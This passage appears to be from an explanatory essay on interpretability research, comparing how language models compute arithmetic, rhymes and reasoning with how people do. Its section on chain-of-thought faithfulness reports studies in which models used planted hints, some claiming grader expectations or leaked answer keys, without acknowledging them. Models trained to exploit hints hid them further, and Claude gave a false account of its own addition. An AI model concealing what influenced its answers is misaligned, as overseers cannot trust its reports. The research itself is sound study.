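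The helix and the heuristics could both be right. A unit that favours answers ending in 8 could be responding to a position on the circle of ten, and one that favours a range could be responding to a position on the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the important units in GPT-J as responding to the helix, and this preserved about 75% of the real units' performance. The two accounts still differ on how systematic the whole calculation is. Until someone isolates the step that combines the numbers, we can't say whether the heuristics are parts of a systematic algorithm or make up the whole calculation.

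### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku computed a single sum in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025). They used the method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, to train a substitute for parts of the model, built from 30 million "features". A feature is a pattern of activity that is usually absent and often has a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas" or "ends in 6". The researchers then calculated which features had activated which others on the way to an answer.

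For 36 + 59, the calculation went roughly as follows:

1. Some features represented the approximate size of each number, and others represented its last digit.
2. On one path, the approximate sizes combined to give a total somewhere around 92.
3. On another path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to features for an answer ending in 5.
4. The two results combined to give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

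Neither path carries digits between columns. The rough path doesn't need to, because it adds whole numbers rather than separate columns. Its total doesn't need to be exact either, since any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough total is within four of the true answer, knowing the last digit is enough to identify that answer.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it isn't how Claude did it. Claude had learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, while training had shaped its way of adding separately, by rewarding correct predictions.

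The trace somewhat resembles human arithmetic, however. People also remember that 6 and 9 make 15 without working it out, and someone choosing between 85, 94 and 95 in a multiple-choice test might estimate the total and check the last digit. But the model estimated the total and found the last digit in parallel, within one forward pass, on a sum that most people would do in columns.

The network's mistakes might look human too. If the rough path had arrived at 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, the same answer a schoolchild gets by forgetting to carry the 1. A teacher would naturally assume a forgotten carry in both cases, but the network's error would have come from a poor estimate.

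Any single trace warrants caution. The substitute model doesn't reproduce the original model exactly, and Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They chose their published examples from these successes. They treat each trace as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

### Planning a rhyme

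Another example in the same study is closer to what people imagine. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence or first identified the state. The trace contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step reasoning.

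The poetry example surprised the researchers more. They gave the model a first line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Since a language model produces one token at a time, they expected it to start the line before selecting a rhyme and find one when it reached the end.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features at that point and activated one for "green", the line became more likely to end in "green". The same change at other positions had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model chose possible last words in advance and used them to plan the rest of the line.

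A person who imagined writing the couplet would probably have guessed this correctly. Someone who reasoned that a model only predicts the next word would have guessed wrong, since predicting that word well may require some idea of the words after it. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model didn't plan or their tools failed to detect it.

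### A shared workspace?

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a structure in a language model that resembles a global workspace. The term comes from a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness, and compete for a workspace that holds very little at a time. Information that enters the workspace becomes available to all the processes, so a person can talk about it, remember it and plan with it. For example, a driver may steer for miles without noticing the road, but when a deer steps out, the driver notices it and can describe it, remember it and decide whether to brake.

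Any transformer provides widespread access by design, because its later layers can read the results of all earlier ones. Baars's theory also requires that the workspace have a limited capacity, that processes compete to get into it, and that the same contents serve many different tasks. A structure with those properties would resemble the human mind more specifically than a planned rhyme does, because the resemblance would be in how the whole system is organised. Whether it would also be evidence of consciousness depends partly on whether the theory is right.

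### Information that is there but not used

Researchers often look for human-like steps with a probe, a small, separate program that they train to predict something from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is about the past. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Similarly, someone could learn to tell from a handwritten letter whether its author was left-handed, even though being left-handed didn't affect what the author wrote.

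The pizza networks are a simple example of this. Zhong and colleagues found that, besides the circles that produce the answers, these networks contain others that are visible on inspection but contribute little to the final predictions. They suspect that these extra circles helped earlier in training and then fell out of use.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found something similar in language models. The models had to predict the next symbol in a sequence that depends on a hidden state, much as a friend's choice of coat depends on weather you can't see. The researchers used probes to look for quantities that known prediction methods would calculate, then changed those quantities to see whether the predictions changed. Changing information that a probe could read in early layers did not affect the predictions, because later layers bypassed it.

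This is why the experiment with California matters more than the discovery of a feature for Texas. If the Texas feature had merely accompanied the answer, replacing it would not have changed the answer. Ablation and patching also have limits. Removing a part that the network uses may do little damage because another part does the same job, and removing a part it doesn't need may do damage because the missing activity disturbs everything that follows. A fair test therefore compares the damage with the damage from removing the same number of parts at random.

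### The parts that resemble a brain

Neuroscientists often report that activity in some part of a network predicts people's brain activity on the same task. As with other information that can be read from a network, the network's answer may not depend on this activity. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in 17 language models with 3 billion to 72 billion weights.

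The task was to continue a pattern. In an earlier experiment, people had looked at seven icons arranged in a pattern such as AAABAAA and chosen the eighth, here B, while researchers recorded their eye movements and EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp. The models did a version with words or symbols, in which the correct continuation of "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" is "risk". There were eight patterns, which form 28 pairs.

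For each pair of patterns, the researchers measured how different people's EEG responses were. They did the same for each attention head, one of the many units that work side by side in an attention step. If a head responded similarly to the patterns that produced similar EEG, it counted as brain-like. The researchers then removed heads in order, starting with the most brain-like, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing heads at random. They repeated this for other rankings:

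| Heads removed first | Largest average loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Those whose output does most to raise the right answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Those that best represent the pattern, whatever the words or format | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Those most like human EEG | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Those that attend to repeated symbols | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
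| Those that attend to the odd one out | 0.3 points at most | Any |

The researchers chose the heads in the first row by patching them and seeing what happened to the answer, so that result is less surprising than it looks. The third row is more informative. In 15 of the 17 models, removing brain-like heads did more harm than removing random ones, so the resemblance wasn't meaningless. But how closely a head resembled the EEG was almost uncorrelated with its effect on the answer (the average correlation was 0.017).

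In every model, the heads that attend to the odd one out had attention resembling where people looked. Yet when the researchers removed 800 of these heads from Llama 3.1-70B, its accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50%. The model depended little on these heads, so their resemblance to human gaze doesn't show that they mattered much to its answers. In five of the eight patterns, the odd symbol is also the answer, so the data can't show why people looked at it.

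Information can be readable in a network's activity without the network using it successfully. Removing 130 of the heads that attend to repeated symbols lowered Llama's accuracy by 5.5 points, but a probe could still identify the pattern from the activity of later heads every time.

Pinier and colleagues used one EEG measure, averaged over people, and it may reflect how people inspected the icons as well as how they reasoned. Another brain measure might identify more important heads. Until someone finds such a measure, correlation with brain activity is a poor guide to which parts of a model produce its answers.

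### Who did what to whom

Brain comparisons also depend heavily on the sentences that researchers choose. If one sentence is about cameras and another is about hospitals, the words alone can be enough to distinguish them, both in a model and in a brain scan. In their *eLife* study, *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) therefore included sentences with similar words but different meanings, such as one in which a cameraman brings equipment to a director and another in which the director brings the cameraman to the equipment.

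Thirty people read 108 such sentences in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The researchers compared the similarity between sentences in the brain's language regions with their similarity according to several kinds of model. They also collected ratings of similarity from 502 other people. For the sentences that share many words, the correlations were:

| How the model represents a sentence | With brain activity | With people's ratings |
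|---|---|---|
| Average of its words, ignoring their order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformer activations | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of how its parts relate | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate entries for who acted, what they acted on, and so on | 0.070 | 0.683 |

Transformers did better than a plain average of words, but sentences with swapped roles were more alike in the transformers than in the brain data. Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers don't combine words and structure into a representation of the sentence the way the brain does.

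The brain correlations are all small, and even people's own ratings of which sentences mean similar things had almost zero correlation with the brain activity. A model's failure to match the scans therefore isn't clear evidence that it represents meaning differently from people. Transformers matched the ratings nearly as well as the best model did.

Language models may still keep track of who did what. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 how similar the sentences were, its answers had a correlation of 0.838 with people's ratings, higher than that of any model in the table. They had also used GPT-4 to label the roles for the model in the last row.

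*Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation, based on four other language models. The overall similarity of the models' activations didn't reflect whether two sentences gave people the same roles, but some attention heads tracked the roles reliably. A comparison that averages over thousands of activations can therefore miss information that only a few parts of the network carry. Probes have a different limitation, because they can find information that no part of the network uses.

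## Do a model's explanations describe how it reached its answer?

Most users can't inspect a network's attention heads, but they can ask the model how it got its answer, and it will usually give a clear, sensible reply. The reply sounds human because the model learned to explain things from people's explanations. Ordinary training never compares the model's explanations with its activations.

Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the 1, although it had used a different method. A user who would also carry the 1 could mistake this explanation for independent confirmation of their guess about Claude's method. The guess and the explanation both come from the way people do sums, so their agreement is not evidence of how the network got its answer.

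### Explanations, working and reports

When a model explains an answer it has already given, it generates new text. Attention can still draw on activations from earlier positions, so some of the information needed for an accurate explanation may be available, but the model can use it only if training has produced a mechanism for doing so. The rules that models stated for the ConceptARC puzzles may also fail to describe how the models reached their answers, since a rule can fit an answer without having produced it.

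A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can affect the answer. It can also leave out something that mattered or include steps that made no difference. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately describes what influenced the answer.

A model may also report on a current internal state, for instance by writing that it is thinking about bread. Such a report could be right by luck, so it counts as introspection only if it depends on the state it describes.

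### Planted hints

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested chains of thought in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1, an open model, in 39%, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. When further training rewarded models for exploiting such hints, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

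Young repeated the main experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions and hints that were more explicit. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint:

| What the hint claimed | Switches to the hinted answer | Share acknowledging the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
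| A tag attached to the question gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to the more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

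The rate depends heavily on the definition. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint instead of 53.9%. The two methods may differ in how they count a chain of thought that mentions the professor but then presents the same answer as the result of independent reasoning. Any change to a prompt can alter an answer, so some switches may also have been coincidences, with no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

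Users often see only the final answer, which is less informative than the chain of thought. By a rough count of key phrases, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and nobody asked the models to list what influenced them.

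When a chain of thought leaves out the hint, the rest of it may still be useful. A model might rule out two options by sound reasoning and use the hint to choose between the other two. The hint is also easy to leave out on these questions, because a model can copy an answer from the prompt in a single forward pass, with no working. Using a hint without mentioning it would be harder if the model had to decode it over many steps. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, made a similar point in the title of a 2025 post, *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*.

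The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models arguing for the same answer to opposite questions. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is the Nile longer than the Danube?" and "Is the Danube longer than the Nile?" and give plausible reasons each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

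### Is the text before the answer "thinking"?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that researchers should stop describing the text a model produces before its answer as "thinking". They accept that producing this text improves models' answers, but they doubt that its meaning is the reason, since training typically rewards a correct answer regardless of the text's content.

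Kambhampati and colleagues' best evidence comes from transformers they trained on mazes, each paired with a record of how A*, a standard search method, had solved it. The record lists the squares A* considered and those it had finished with, so a program can check every step. The transformers often produced an invalid record and then a correct path. The researchers then trained other transformers on mazes paired with the records for different mazes. Accuracy stayed high when all the records were correct and when all were swapped, and fell only when the training data mixed the two. The researchers suggest that a consistent pattern helps the model even if the pattern has nothing to do with the problem.

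Transformers trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long records for an empty grid, where A* would need hardly any search. So the match between people's response times and the length of models' chains of thought may not hold for problems unlike those in training.

Kambhampati and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1's long, meandering chains of thought were the best material for training another model, but people rated them the least interpretable. In a separate experiment, showing people a chain of thought or a summary of it made them trust the answer more, whether or not the answer was correct.

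This is a strong case against trusting an answer just because its working looks human. The wider claim, that the text has no dependable meaning, is harder to establish from mazes. A transformer trained on swapped records learns that the record doesn't match the current maze, so it has to find the path some other way. The task therefore doesn't require a meaningful record, but a model trained on meaningful records could still use them.

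Some tasks are hard for a network to do without writing out the steps. Zhou and colleagues' transformers, for example, did better at the parity problem when they wrote "even" or "odd" after each 1. Each word records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, which is what a reader would take it to mean. We should therefore expect a model's reasoning to depend more on the text it writes when a problem is long than when it can answer from memory.

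Researchers can test this by altering a model's written reasoning and seeing whether its answer changes. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Tamera Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that models could still reach correct answers after their chains of thought had been cut short or had errors added. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a newer experiment in which corrupting a step affected the answer only in the first 70% to 85% of the reasoning, so the later steps apparently had no influence. The same paper cites evidence that models sometimes settle on an answer before writing any reasoning, and that training only for correct answers can lower the faithfulness of the reasoning by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy.

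The word "aha" in DeepSeek-R1's output is poor evidence that the model changed its plan, because people write it when they solve problems and the model learned from their writing. But Kambhampati and colleagues go too far when they dismiss it on the grounds that the model has no internal state that could suddenly change. Claude's planned rhymes were present in its activations before it wrote any word of the line, so a network can contain a plan that its text doesn't yet show. Researchers could check the activations to see whether an "aha" marks a change of plan.

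### Asking a model about an inserted concept

To test whether a model can report its own state, researchers need to know what that state is. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this problem by creating the state. He recorded a Claude model's activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. What remains is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents bread. He could then add it to the activations while the model was dealing with something else:

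new activations = old activations + strength × bread vector

Lindsey told the model that a researcher would inject thoughts into its mind on some trials, then asked whether it detected one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model coherently said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because the vector makes the model more likely to write "bread", and once it has written the word, it could infer the injection from its own text, as any reader could.

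Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, neither it nor the other publicly released models reported one, although some versions trained to avoid refusals often did. To check whether the vectors simply made the model say yes, Lindsey also injected them during unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model didn't say yes more often.

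Most attempts failed. With the vector for "ocean", for example, the model answered that it noticed nothing and added that the ocean remained calm. Even successful reports contained details nobody could check, such as a claim that the thought felt unnatural. Lindsey warns that the model may have made up these details, since its training text contains many descriptions of people's inner lives.

In another experiment, he put the word "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally said the word was an accident. If he had injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word had no such effect. The model's judgment of what it had intended therefore depended on something about its earlier state,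 even though its explanation was false.

Lindsey suggested that the first result might come from a mechanism that detects anything out of the ordinary. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this idea on open models, because outsiders can't inject activations into Claude. In some trials, they left the activations alone and used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought here too. The models could only answer "injection" or "nothing", so this alone proves little. But when the researchers added a manipulated prompt as a third option, the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart.

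A model could produce such reports by following a simple rule, reporting an injection whenever its activations were unusual, without representing anything about its own thoughts. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection in this stronger sense is insufficient, but they do not rule it out.

Other studies from 2026 reached similar conclusions about open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that two open models could often detect an injection but could not reliably name the concept, and that a frequent wrong guess was "apple". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that an injection can make small models more likely to answer "yes" to any question, which Lindsey had ruled out only for Claude. Accuracy also depends on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), adding a document about introspection cut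 one Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, although such a document helped a Qwen model.

A state can also affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a pattern associated with pain into a model, which changed its behaviour. The model could be trained to name the pattern without error, but without that training it reported the pattern no more often than in matched controls, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

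Some evidence points the other way. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) traced reports of injections to a small set of attention heads and found similar sets in three families of models, so the reports seem to have a specific mechanism. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) claims that leading models have information about how they would respond that an outside observer can't infer. Lindsey would call this self-modelling rather than introspection, because someone can know what they tend to do without observing what is happening in their mind.

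### Would people do better?

People's explanations of their own behaviour can fail in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint when he asked how they had got the idea. Everyone who had also seen a useless hint beforehand credited that one.

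In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

Nisbett and Wilson also described several of their experiments to people who hadn't taken part. These observers predicted much the same influences as the participants had reported, including the wrong ones. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that participants had used everyday theories about what usually causes what, rather than looking inward. Claude's account of carrying the 1 fits this description well.

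The experiments support a narrower conclusion. In one, students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" were later more likely to give a related answer, such as "Tide" when asked for a detergent. The pairs raised the frequency of such answers from 10% to 20%, so about half of the students who gave one would probably have done so anyway. A student who explained the answer by saying "My mother uses Tide" may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson concede that other causes could have mattered more, and that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish.

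The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon became their best-known opponents. They argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to if they think aloud while working, but have to guess when someone later asks them why they did something. If Ericsson and Simon are right, someone who mutters "carry the 1" during a sum is giving a more reliable report than someone who explains a choice of stockings afterwards. Hurlburt's *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (1990) treats the two positions as typical of a polarised debate. Almost thirty years after the original article, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) called its legacy mixed, because psychologists cited it constantly but no research programme had continued the work.

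So the fact that people and networks both sometimes invent explanations doesn't show whether they think or solve problems in the same way. A person who misremembers why they chose some stockings and a network that misdescribes how it did a sum may have nothing else in common.

### When a self-report is evidence

A model's self-report is evidence for a claim only if the model is more likely to give that report when the claim is true than when it is false. If a model would describe the school method of addition just as often whichever method it had used, its description is not evidence that it used the school method.

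Researchers can adapt Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers by giving a second model the same question and answer and asking it how the first model probably got there. If the second model's account is just as accurate, the first model's account is not evidence that it has special access to its own process. A model's report of an injected concept passes this test more easily, because nothing in the prompt reveals which concept the researcher chose. But naming an injected concept doesn't show that a model can describe the procedure it used to reach an answer.

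Dillon Plunkett and colleagues came closer to that in 2025. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. In choosing a flat, for example, rent might count twice as much as size. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices. Singh and colleagues point out that these reports may come from stored knowledge about the model rather than from monitoring it as it chooses. Either way, the reports describe how much each feature mattered, but not the steps that combined them.

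Researchers can test whether a model uses the steps in its chain of thought. If it writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", they can change the 15 to 14 and see whether the final answer changes to match. If it does, the written step is part of how the model reached its answer, and at that level of detail the procedure resembles a schoolchild's. The network still has to produce the 15 within a forward pass, perhaps by combining positions on a circle.

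## What other metaphors describe how networks work, and what does each predict?

People who explain a network by imagining themselves in its place are using a person as a metaphor for the network. Others have compared language models to parrots, photocopies, libraries and ghosts. A metaphor in science applies the structure of something familiar to something unfamiliar, which suggests what to expect. For example, physicists compared a gas to a swarm of tiny billiard balls. Balls that bounce off the walls of a box push on them, which suggests why a gas exerts pressure, but the balls' colours have no counterpart in a gas. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse argued that a comparison helps research most through the properties nobody has checked yet, because they give researchers something to test.

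To judge a metaphor for neural networks, we need to know what its parts stand for in the network, what it predicts, and which results fit or conflict with those predictions. A metaphor that fits every possible result doesn't help predict what a network will do.

### The parrot

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues compared language models to parrots, which can repeat a sentence without knowing what it means. They argued that a language model similarly joins pieces of text from its training data based on how likely they are to occur together, not on what they mean. The word "stochastic" means that chance plays a part in this process.

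If they are right, a model should do well on questions that resemble its training text and write fluent nonsense elsewhere. The problem about Oliver's kiwis fits this prediction. School word problems seldom include irrelevant numbers, so a model that follows the usual pattern will subtract the five small kiwis. The network that learned to add on a clock face doesn't fit, because it solved sums it had never seen. That network was tiny and did nothing else, but it shows that training on examples can produce a general method.

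The comparison also implies that models don't understand what they write. As with the Chinese Room, testing a model's answers can't settle whether it understands them, so good results are evidence only against the prediction about performance.

### The blurred copy

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) begins with a faulty photocopier. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy labelled all three as 14.13. To save space, the copier stored a single image for parts of the page that looked alike, and it had reused one label for all three rooms. The copied labels were sharp, without the smudging that would have warned the workers of an error.

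Chiang compares the web to an original file, the model to a compressed copy, and an answer to an attempt to reconstruct part of the original. This comparison predicts that a model will convey the gist of a page better than its exact words, and that it will fill gaps with plausible but false details. Chat assistants are known to invent book titles and court cases, for example. Chiang also expected quality to fall if developers trained models on other models' output, as it does when someone photocopies a photocopy. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported this effect in 2024 after training a series of models on text from earlier ones.

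Chiang said the comparison would stop applying when models produced text as good as the text they learned from, so that developers could use it to train new models. That has partly happened. DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, for example, were good material for training another model. But developers often keep only the text whose final answers a program has checked, and the checking adds information that a copy of a copy wouldn't have.

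A compressed file can contain rules as well as fragments. Chiang imagines compressing a file of a million sums, and says the best way would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. He thought GPT-3 hadn't worked out these rules, because it was almost always right with two-digit numbers but right only 10% of the time with five-digit ones. The clock-face network, however, did replace its memorised sums with a method. So we can't tell whether a network has kept examples or rules just from the fact that training compresses text.

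*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a blog post replying to Chiang, suggests that training removes the randomness from human writing, much as a factory removes the water from orange juice. This metaphor predicts that adding randomness back will produce new text of the same kind as the original, rather than the damaged copy of old text that Chiang's metaphor predicts.

### Problems nobody had solved

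If a model is like a parrot or a blurred copy of the web, it should struggle when the answer isn't in its training text. Such questions are hard to find because so much is on the web. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published, as we would expect from a copy of the web.

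Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a stricter test. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 that he considered important and difficult and were still open in August 2026. Five models had one attempt at each, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more.

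Astra couldn't have copied these solutions, because nobody knew of any in August 2026, its training data ended earlier, and it had no internet access. It did have about 476,000 mathematics papers and could keep trying until a proof passed. But a parrot that blindly shuffled known techniques would rarely succeed, because there are far too many possible proofs, and Astra solved one of the problems in all six of its attempts. Quanta Magazine reports that an AI solution to an Erdős problem used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to it before.

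These results count heavily against the idea that a model can only return what someone has already written. They don't show that models find new problems easy, since Epoch AI made 172 attempts on the problems that Astra never solved. But people had also failed to solve those problems, so the failures aren't evidence for the parrot metaphor in particular. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a large set of proofs that OpenAI released that month.

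### A technology like print or markets

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares models to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies rather than to a creature. All of these let people use information that other people have gathered. The price of wheat, for example, reflects what thousands of farmers and bakers know, although none of them knows all of it. Similarly, a language model makes a great deal of human writing available in a new form.

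This comparison predicts that models will contain the most information about the subjects people have written about most, and that their largest effects will come from changing how people find and use each other's knowledge, as print did. *AI as Social Technology*, a later paper by two of the four, calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

Astra's work on the Erdős problems fits the comparison in one way, since it could draw on the papers of thousands of mathematicians. But unlike a library or a market, it also wrote and ran programs, passed parts of the work to copies of itself and decided what to try next, sometimes for more than 15 hours. Farrell and colleagues can reply that people chose the problems, so Astra's persistence isn't evidence that it had aims of its own.

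Comparing models to print or markets is more useful for asking what they will do to schools or newspapers than for predicting how a model will answer a question. For example, the comparison gives no reason to expect GPT-4 to count to 30 more reliably than to 29.

### The alien and the ghost

People who call a network an alien usually mean that it is intelligent in a way unlike ours. Vision networks that classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant fit this description well, and so does Claude's way of adding 36 and 59. Claude's planned rhymes fit less well, since a person would plan a rhyme too. The metaphor's main weakness is that it predicts that a network will differ from us but not how. That is a good reason to test a network before trusting it, but it doesn't help us choose the tests.

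In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy said that AI research "is not about building animals. It is about summoning ghosts" (quoted in Hua, *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*). Evolution shaped animals, whereas language models are trained to imitate what people have put on the internet. In an interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Karpathy described the models as fully digital and mimicking humans, and so as a different kind of intelligence.

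A ghost sounds like the person it came from but has no body to feed or protect. The metaphor predicts that a model will talk about hunger, or about carrying the 1, because people do, whether or not anything in the network corresponds to the words. Claude's false account of its own addition clearly fits this prediction. Astra's proofs fit the metaphor poorly, because nobody had written them for it to imitate. Developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers, which rewards any method that gets the right answer. Karpathy allows for this, saying that researchers can and should make the ghosts more animal-like over time.

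He also suggested that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds. A plane and a bird both need lift, so engineers can learn something from birds, but a plane doesn't flap its wings. If so, networks and people should resemble each other where a task can be done in only a few ways, and differ elsewhere.

### What was the system trained to do?

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, start from the task that shaped a language model, which is autoregression, or predicting the next token from the ones before it. They compare training to evolution, which can suit an animal's abilities to how it lives. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year, remembers places better than the scrub jay, which depends less on buried food. Evolution can also leave problems behind when an animal starts living differently. People who walk upright get bad backs because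 our ancestors' spines evolved for walking on four legs.

To apply this to a language model, we ask what it was trained to do, what text it was trained on and what machinery it has. We then ask what would go wrong if someone used it for something else. RASP deals with the machinery. McCoy and colleagues focus on the task and the text. They predict that a model will do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. They expect this even when the task has a fixed procedure and likelihood should make no difference.

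Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 2, "Well" becomes "Ygnn". A person decodes a message by moving every letter back the same number of places, and someone who can do this for one shift can do it for any. If anything, smaller shifts are easier because they take less counting.

Web text contains some shifts much more often than others. People use a shift of 13 in online forums to hide spoilers, a shift of 3 is famous because Julius Caesar used it, and 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea. In a large sample of web text, 13 was about 60 times as common as 2. McCoy and colleagues told GPT-4 which shift they had used, gave it an example and asked it to decode 100 ordinary sentences for each shift:

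| Shift | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 13 | About 50% |
| Any other | Below 3% |

Given "Well, if they don't come, so be it" with each letter shifted by 2, GPT-4 answered "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it." It could handle shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2, which someone who imagined doing the task would not expect. Tokenization doesn't explain the failure, because GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of the words in a separate test.

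Other tasks followed the same pattern. GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. The best check is sorting numbers, because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending.

It is unclear why GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in the sample. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from their sample. Outsiders seldom know exactly what a company trained its model on, which limits how precise predictions based on training data can be.

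### Why a likely answer wins

With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences whose words were in an unlikely order. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

probability of a sentence given the coded message ∝ probability of the coded message given the sentence × probability of the sentence

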